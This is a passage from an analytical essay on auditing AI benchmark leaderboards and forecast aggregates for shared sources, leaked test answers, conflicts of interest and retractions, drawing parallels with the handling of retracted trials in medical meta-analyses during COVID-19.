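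Two trends can also seem to confirm each other because they share measurements. Ho and colleagues predicted a capability score for October 2028 without using METR's data, then used METR's time horizons to translate the score into tasks lasting 17 weeks. Epoch AI says that 5 points on its index roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, the index's growth of 14 points a year equals a doubling every 4.3 months. This is close to the 4 and 4.5 months that Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated in April from METR's data. The agreement is not independent confirmation, because the conversion rate came from comparing the index with METR's time horizons.

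### Markets that settle on the Arena

Forecasters can also share the source used to judge their forecasts. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* gives the rules of a betting market that settles on Chatbot Arena's ranking. If two companies remain tied, the first alphabetically wins, so Google would beat xAI. If Chatbot Arena's site is offline, settlement is delayed until it returns. If it never returns, the market settles on another source, which the rules do not name.

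Traders in two markets bet on which company would have the best model at noon, New York time, on 30 November 2025. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?* describes a market that used Arena scores with style control off, and Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of November?* describes one that used scores with style control on. Style control adjusts for features such as an answer's length and formatting. This one setting could have made the markets pay out on different companies, despite their nearly identical titles.

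Adding more traders would not correct a fault in the ranking, because traders make money by predicting the ranking, faults included. Suppose a trader is 70% sure that company A has the better model but 80% sure that company B will rank first on the Arena, perhaps because B tested many private variants. She should buy B's contract at any price below 80 cents. If other traders agree with her, the price will settle near 80 cents, and readers may mistake this for an 80% chance that B has the best model.

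If the Arena then ranks the worse model first, the market pays out as if that model were better. Everyone who bet on the better model loses money, and the error enters the forecasters' track records. Suppose ten markets each compare two companies, and the Arena ranks the wrong one first in three of them. One forecaster gives the better model an 80% chance in every market. Her average Brier score would be 0.04 if all ten settled correctly, but the three wrong settlements raise it to 0.22. Another forecaster studies only the Arena and always gives the model it will rank first an 80% chance, so he scores 0.04. An aggregator that weights people by the inverse of their Brier scores would give him 5.5 times her weight, even on later questions that have nothing to do with the Arena.

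The same error can reach AI forecasters through training. Aitchison and colleagues trained their forecasting model on past questions, and other developers may do the same. If a question was resolved incorrectly, every model trained on that wrong answer could learn the same mistake.

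## A procedure for auditing the sources of an aggregate

The table compares the cases so far, including whether each fault affected the level of scores, the ranking of models or both.

| Case | Fault | Who found it | Time hidden | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 1 | Leaked questions, wrong answers | Hugging Face, which ran it | About a year | Not measured |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | Near-duplicate tests | Outside researchers | 21 months | Rankings, mainly at the top |
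| Price study using Epoch's data | Suspected leaks in six benchmarks | The study's own author | Unknown | Levels |
| SWE-bench Verified | Unfair tests, leaked fixes | OpenAI, its co-creator | 18 months | Levels, perhaps the order of close models |
| FrontierMath | Undisclosed funding and access | Epoch AI in part, then a forum post | One to two months | No effect shown |
| FrontierMath | Errors in 42% of problems | Epoch AI, its maker | 18 months | Mostly levels |
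| Chatbot Arena | Private variants | Outside researchers, some at a competitor | Unknown, perhaps a year | Rankings of close models |
| Panels of AI judges | Shared mistakes | Outside researchers | Unknown | Accuracy of verdicts |
| Mercor | Breach | The hackers announced it | Under a week | Unknown |
| AEF-1 | No question about past jobs | Outside critic | One year | Unknown |
| AI forecasts | Shared reliance on METR | The forecasters disclosed it | Not hidden | Levels (predicted dates) |

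The organisations that made or ran the tests mostly caught faults in the questions. They had the answer keys and the models' failed attempts, which outsiders often lack. But they took a year or more, and their earlier checks had missed many faults, including all 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

Outsiders found most of the problems with related sources and privileged access, including the duplicate tests, Arena's private variants and the judges' shared mistakes. An operator has less reason to look for these problems because many result from its own choices and business arrangements. An audit therefore needs a written record that outsiders can check.

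### Recording where each source comes from

For each source, the record should list who made it, who paid for it, what raw material it uses, who or what grades the answers, who can see the questions and answers, and which version produced the score. For an outside evaluator, it should also list staff members' recent employers and pending job offers, which AEF-1's checklist leaves out.

Suppose an aggregate is the plain average of five tests, and its publisher has compiled this record for them:

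| Test | Model X | Model Y | Maker | Funder | Raw material | Grader | Access | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 72 | University | Research council | Exam papers from one website | Answer key | Public | 1.0 |
| B | 83 | 72 | Data vendor | Itself | The same papers, reworded | AI judge | Public | 2.1 |
| C | 82 | 72 | Software company | Itself | The same papers, translated | Answer key | Public | 1.3 |
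| D | 62 | 69 | Nonprofit | Donors | New questions by teachers | The same AI judge | Private | 1.0 |
| E | 61 | 69 | Research institute | Foundation | New questions by engineers | Software checks | Private | 1.2 |

X leads 74.4 to 70.8 on the mean and 82 to 72 on the median. It stays ahead by at least 1.5 points if an analyst drops any single test. Anyone who saw only the scores would probably call the result robust.

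Tests A, B and C all use the same exam papers, whose answers have leaked. The tests have different makers and funders, so only the column for raw material shows that they are not independent.

### Grouping sources by origin

Two sources belong in the same group if a single event could distort both, such as a leak, a fault in a shared judge or pressure from a common funder. A source can belong to several groups. In the example, A, B and C form one group because of the exam papers, and B and D form another because of the judge.

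The auditor needs to group models too, since many are near-copies of one another. Hardy and colleagues found that, on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a model's contributor explained about 9% of the variation relevant to rankings, more than its architecture did.

### Testing the groups

The auditor then checks for redundancy and contamination. Redundant tests rank many models nearly the same way, and their labels don't reliably show this overlap. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can operate software tools, lists 20 categories, but Sha and Zhao found that a single dimension of difference between models accounted for 81% of the variance.

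Redundancy is a reason to recheck the record, but not to discard a test. Contamination is more serious. In the example, X averages 83 on the exam-based tests and 61.5 on the other two, while Y averages 72 and 69. The leak could explain X's larger gap, but so could real strength in exam subjects.

Fresh questions of equal difficulty on the same subjects would help distinguish these explanations. If X fell to 65 while Y stayed near 72, the leak would be the likely cause. If X still scored 83, the auditor should keep the exam-based tests, though perhaps count them only once. The new questions should differ in style from the old, so that soft contamination does not raise scores on both.

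### Recomputing the result without each group

A leave-one-source-out test recomputes the aggregate without everything that depends on one origin. Dropping one test at a time is not enough, because two of the three exam-based tests always remain. In this table, all figures are means unless marked otherwise:

| Calculation | X | Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five tests | 74.4 | 70.8 | X by 3.6 |
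| All five tests, median | 82 | 72 | X by 10 |
| Without A, the closest result after dropping one test | 72.0 | 70.5 | X by 1.5 |
| Without B and D, which share a judge | 75.7 | 71.0 | X by 4.7 |
| A, B and C counted as one test | 68.7 | 70.0 | Y by 1.3 |
| Without A, B and C | 61.5 | 69.0 | Y by 7.5 |

If A, B and C only repeat the same evidence, counting them as one test is the right correction. If leaked answers inflated X's scores on them, the average of those scores is inflated even when the three count as one test, so the auditor has to remove or replace all three.

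An auditor who doesn't know how much the leak helped can calculate how much it would have to help to change the ranking. X leads Y by a total of 18 points over the five tests, so Y is really ahead if the leak raised X's score relative to Y's by more than 6 points on each exam-based test.

The publisher should report the range of results and the reason for it. Here, X leads by 3.6 points on average across all five tests, but Y leads by 1.3 points if the exam-based tests together count as one test, and by 7.5 points if they are excluded. If the auditor confirms that the leak helped X, the main published result should exclude the exam-based tests. That leaves only two tests, which are weak evidence. If each has 200 questions, Y's 7.5-point lead has a margin of error of about 6.6 points.

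An index such as Epoch's needs a complete refit without the group.

### Publishing changes and responding to a withdrawal

The publisher should give each change to a source a date, a version number and a stated reason, and keep the old result beside the new one. When a maker withdraws a source, the publisher should recompute past results without it and leave it out of future ones.

When a source is withdrawn, the publisher should also check which other sources share its origin. Suppose the maker of test A withdraws it because the answers leaked. Without A, X still leads Y by 72.0 to 70.5, and a publisher that stopped there would announce that the ranking had not changed. But the record shows that tests B and C use the same papers as A, and Y leads once all three are removed.

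### What a different averaging rule can do

A publisher could also try to protect a leaderboard by choosing an aggregation rule that is hard to manipulate. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) compared four rules by treating tests as voters and models as candidates, so that training on a test resembles bribing a voter. For each model, they calculated the smallest number of tests its developer would have to train on for it to rank first. They assumed that training raises the score on a chosen test to 100% and leaves the model's other scores unchanged.

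Two of the rules were the mean and the median. Mean win rate takes the share of other models that a model matches or beats on each test, then averages those shares. Pairwise majority puts a model first if it matches or beats every rival on at least half the tests. The data covered 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BBH. For the median model, the developer would have to train on this many tests:

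| Rule | MMLU, 57 subjects | BBH, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

By this measure, mean win rate is the hardest aggregate to manipulate. A very large gain on a few tests can raise a mean score a lot, but it raises a win rate only if the model overtakes rivals on those tests.

The median model is far from first place, though, and developers near the top have more reason to cheat. On BBH, training on five tasks or fewer would put 0.98% of models first under the mean, 1.04% under the median, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. Mean win rate therefore loses much of its advantage among the strongest models, and the median is no better than the mean.

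Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the cheapest set of tests to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method is fast in every case. That hardness gives little practical protection, since they found exact answers for both datasets with standard software.

Their count treats each test as a separate target, but MMLU's 57 subjects belong to one dataset. A single leaked copy could therefore cover all 57, which is more than the 44.5 needed.

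Win rates are also weak because they depend on which other models take part. In the example, X beats Y on three of the five tests, so X's mean win rate is 60% and Y's is 40%. Adding a third model that scores 50 on A, B and C and 65 on D and E leaves X at 60% but raises Y to 70%. Y then takes first place, although neither model's scores have changed. Stanford's HELM leaderboard started with mean win rate, but its 2025 version used mean scores, partly because of this problem.

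X leads under all four rules when the five tests count separately, but Y leads under all four when A, B and C count as one test. The choice of rule makes no difference here because the scores alone do not show that those three tests share leaked material.

### When more tasks do not help

Adding tasks is another common remedy for an unreliable ranking. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this helps on leaderboards for AI agents. The study analysed 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks, though nearly all of the attempts came from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the underlying model and how much from its scaffold.

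For a ranking of models on one benchmark, their measure of reliability is:

reliability = M/(M + T/t + S/s + E/(ts))

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. T is the variance from models being unusually good or bad at particular tasks, S is the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and E is the remaining variance. The benchmark has t tasks and s scaffolds. A reliability of 1 means the ranking reflects only lasting differences between models.

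Adding tasks shrinks T/t and E/(ts) towards zero but leaves S/s unchanged, so reliability cannot rise above M/(M + S/s). If M and S are equal, the limit is 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.89 with eight.

The scaffold effects were large. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete systems (a particular model with a particular scaffold), but only from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves. Adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise a benchmark's reliability for ranking models by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

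Spreading the same number of tasks over different benchmarks helped much more, raising projected reliability from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. The full set of tests cost more than $47,000, whereas running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71.

These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues checked the pooled results against four outside benchmarks. Their adjusted estimates of model ability agreed with the outside rankings better than plain averages did (mean rank correlation of 0.79 versus 0.46), but each comparison included only 6 to 20 models.

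They also refitted the pooled model, leaving out one benchmark at a time. Uncertainty increased most when they removed CORE-Bench Hard, the benchmark that best separated the models. A large change after removing a source is therefore a reason to examine it, but the source may turn out to be the best in the pool.

High reliability does not rule out contamination, because an advantage from memorised answers also counts towards M. In the example, a thousand more questions from the same exam papers would leave X's score just as inflated.

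### Medicine's experience with pooled evidence

Medical researchers pool clinical trials in meta-analyses, and several influential sources proved unreliable during the COVID-19 pandemic. The data company Surgisphere claimed to hold patient records from hospitals around the world. According to *Antimalarial and cytotoxic drugs on COVID-19 and the cardiovascular burden*, a *Lancet* study published on 22 May 2020 used records of 96,032 patients from 671 hospitals and linked the drugs chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine to lower survival.

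France's drug regulator then stopped hydroxychloroquine trials from enrolling new patients. On 5 June, some of the study's authors retracted it because they could not complete an independent audit of the data (*COVID-19 therapeutics*). The *New England Journal of Medicine* also retracted a study that used Surgisphere's data (*Open science saves lives* covers both retractions). Surgisphere had also supplied the data for an April 2020 preprint on ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, which reported death rates of 0.7% with ivermectin and 18.6% without (*Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*). Anyone who counted journals and drugs would have listed three separate sources, but a column for raw material would have shown that all three used Surgisphere's data.

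Removing a bad source does not prove the opposite of what it claimed. The *Lancet* retraction, for example, did not show that hydroxychloroquine worked. On the same day, investigators in RECOVERY, a large trial with its own patients, announced that the drug had not reduced deaths.

The ivermectin research is a closer parallel to a leaderboard, because one withdrawn trial affected several meta-analyses. On 14 July 2021 the preprint server Research Square withdrew an Egyptian trial by Elgazzar and colleagues after receiving evidence of plagiarism and anomalies in the data. The next month another team submitted a meta-analysis that included the trial. The team wrote in its *Correction* that it had not known of the withdrawal.

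That meta-analysis, *Ivermectin for Prophylaxis and Treatment of COVID-19* (Cruciani et al., 2021), found that ivermectin cut the death rate among severely ill patients by 17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 24. Without the Egyptian trial, the estimate was 14 points, but the interval ran from a reduction of 30 points to an increase of 2. The central estimate barely changed, so an analyst who looked only at it would have missed that the evidence was no longer strong enough to show a benefit.

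In a blog post published by NEJM (2022), a journal editor describes how another team offered to retract its favourable meta-analysis as soon as the fraud came to light, then published a new analysis. The effect on survival became negligible once the fraudulent and potentially flawed trials were removed. A later meta-analysis of 40 trials, *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, found no significant effect on deaths among either hospital patients or outpatients.

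*Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) measured how removing retracted trials changes the results of meta-analyses. According to *Beyond retractions*, a commentary on the study, removing them changed the statistical significance of 16% of the affected meta-analyses and reversed the direction of the effect in 8.4%. Evidence from the distorted reviews had reached 157 clinical guidelines. Most of the results kept their significance and direction, but identifying which ones required recomputing them.

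Retractions can take years, so reviewers now have tools for finding untrustworthy trials themselves. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) provides 21 checks, beginning with whether a trial has a retraction or other published warning. Two reviewers apply the checks separately, then agree on a judgement and write down their reasons. They exclude trials that raise serious concerns, but no fixed number of failed checks triggers exclusion. If a trial raises only some concerns, they calculate the result with and without it.

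In a test of the tool, 37 of 40 users thought their judgements were reasonable. This shows that they found the checks usable, but not that the checks separate sound trials from bad ones.

Much of this also applies to AI evaluation. An aggregator can start with a quick search for withdrawals and corrections, which would have found OpenAI's notice about SWE-bench Verified. It can also have two reviewers judge the sources and write down their reasons, then calculate the result with and without the doubtful sources. INSPECT-SR does not assess conflicts of interest, so the aggregator needs to check for those separately.

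Other parts of meta-analysis practice are harder to apply to AI evaluations. The data from a completed trial stay the same, whereas a benchmark can be sound for a 2024 model and compromised for a 2026 model that trained on the answers. Auditors of AI evaluations therefore have to judge each combination of model and test. The trials in a meta-analysis also usually study the same treatment, while the benchmarks in an index cover different abilities. If only tests A, B and C cover mathematics, removing them leaves an aggregate that no longer measures it, so replacing them would be better. AI evaluators can usually write and run a new test in much less time than it takes to repeat a clinical trial.

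### Shared formats for evaluation records

Aggregators can start from an existing record format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) describes a shared format for evaluation results and a public collection of them, which the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched in February 2026. Each record covers who ran the test and whether they also developed the model, how they accessed the model, what settings they used and what the score means. It can also include the model's answer to every question.

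By 4 May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Nobody can edit an accepted record. Contributors correct or retract it through a separate notice, so others can still reproduce an aggregate that used the original. The collection also keeps conflicting results, such as LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8, which came from different testing software.

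Many of the records are incomplete. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* explains that contributors can leave fields blank, which keeps old results in the collection but makes them harder to audit. Batzner and colleagues found that, on average across the 31 source formats, only 23% of records included the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are.

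*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and lets readers trace a composite score back to individual results. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where both developers and outsiders had reported on the same model and benchmark, developers had filled in none of these settings and outsiders 16.6%.

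OpenEval and Hugging Face's Community Evals also collect results. Contributors can copy Every Eval Ever scores to Community Evals, which shows them on the model's page with a link to the full record, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. OpenEval organises its collection by individual question, which should make faulty answer keys easier to find.

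Every Eval Ever's main fields describe how someone ran a test, so an aggregator would still have to find out who funded the test and where its questions came from. Evaluation Cards can supply some of this background, but had descriptions for only 211 of its 635 benchmarks.

### Costs and objections

Secrecy is the hardest obstacle, because outsiders cannot check private questions. But a maker can still publish the rest of the record, including the funder, the type of raw material and everyone with access. It can also let an outside auditor inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could leak them, so sharing a small random sample may be safer than sharing the full set. Once the maker retires the test, it can publish the questions.

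Excluding every conflicted source would often leave too little evidence, because Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of combinations of model and benchmark. When a conflict is the only concern, the auditor should therefore also calculate the aggregate without the source, rather than exclude it automatically. Second reports are still worth obtaining, because scores differed by more than Evaluation Cards' 5% threshold in 52% of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation.

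An aggregator could keep doubtful sources and give them less weight, but any particular discount is arbitrary. Nobody knows whether a conflict of interest should cost a test 10% of its weight or 50%. The aggregator can avoid choosing by reporting the weight at which the ranking changes. If D and E keep a weight of 1 and each exam-based test gets a weight of w, X leads when:

249w + 123 > 216w + 138

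The numbers on the left are X's total scores on the exam-based tests and on the other two, and the numbers on the right are Y's. X leads only if w is above 0.45, so Y leads for readers who would discount the exam-based tests by more than about 55%.

Grouping also needs judgement, because almost all tests have something in common. Many are in English, and many come from the same few countries. Someone who wants a particular winner could choose groups that favour it, since there are 52 ways to divide even five tests into groups. The auditor should fix the groups before seeing the scores, have a second person group the sources separately, and publish both results if they disagree.

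The work is feasible for a large index. Users of INSPECT-SR took a median of 45 minutes per trial. At that rate, two reviewers would need about 90 hours in total for the 59 benchmarks in Epoch's index, though tracing a benchmark's raw material could take longer. Rerunning tests requires far more resources, and Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing all the results in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. An auditor with a limited budget should first rerun or replace the groups whose removal changes the ranking. In the example, the auditor would start with the exam-based tests and could deal with the judge that B and D share later.
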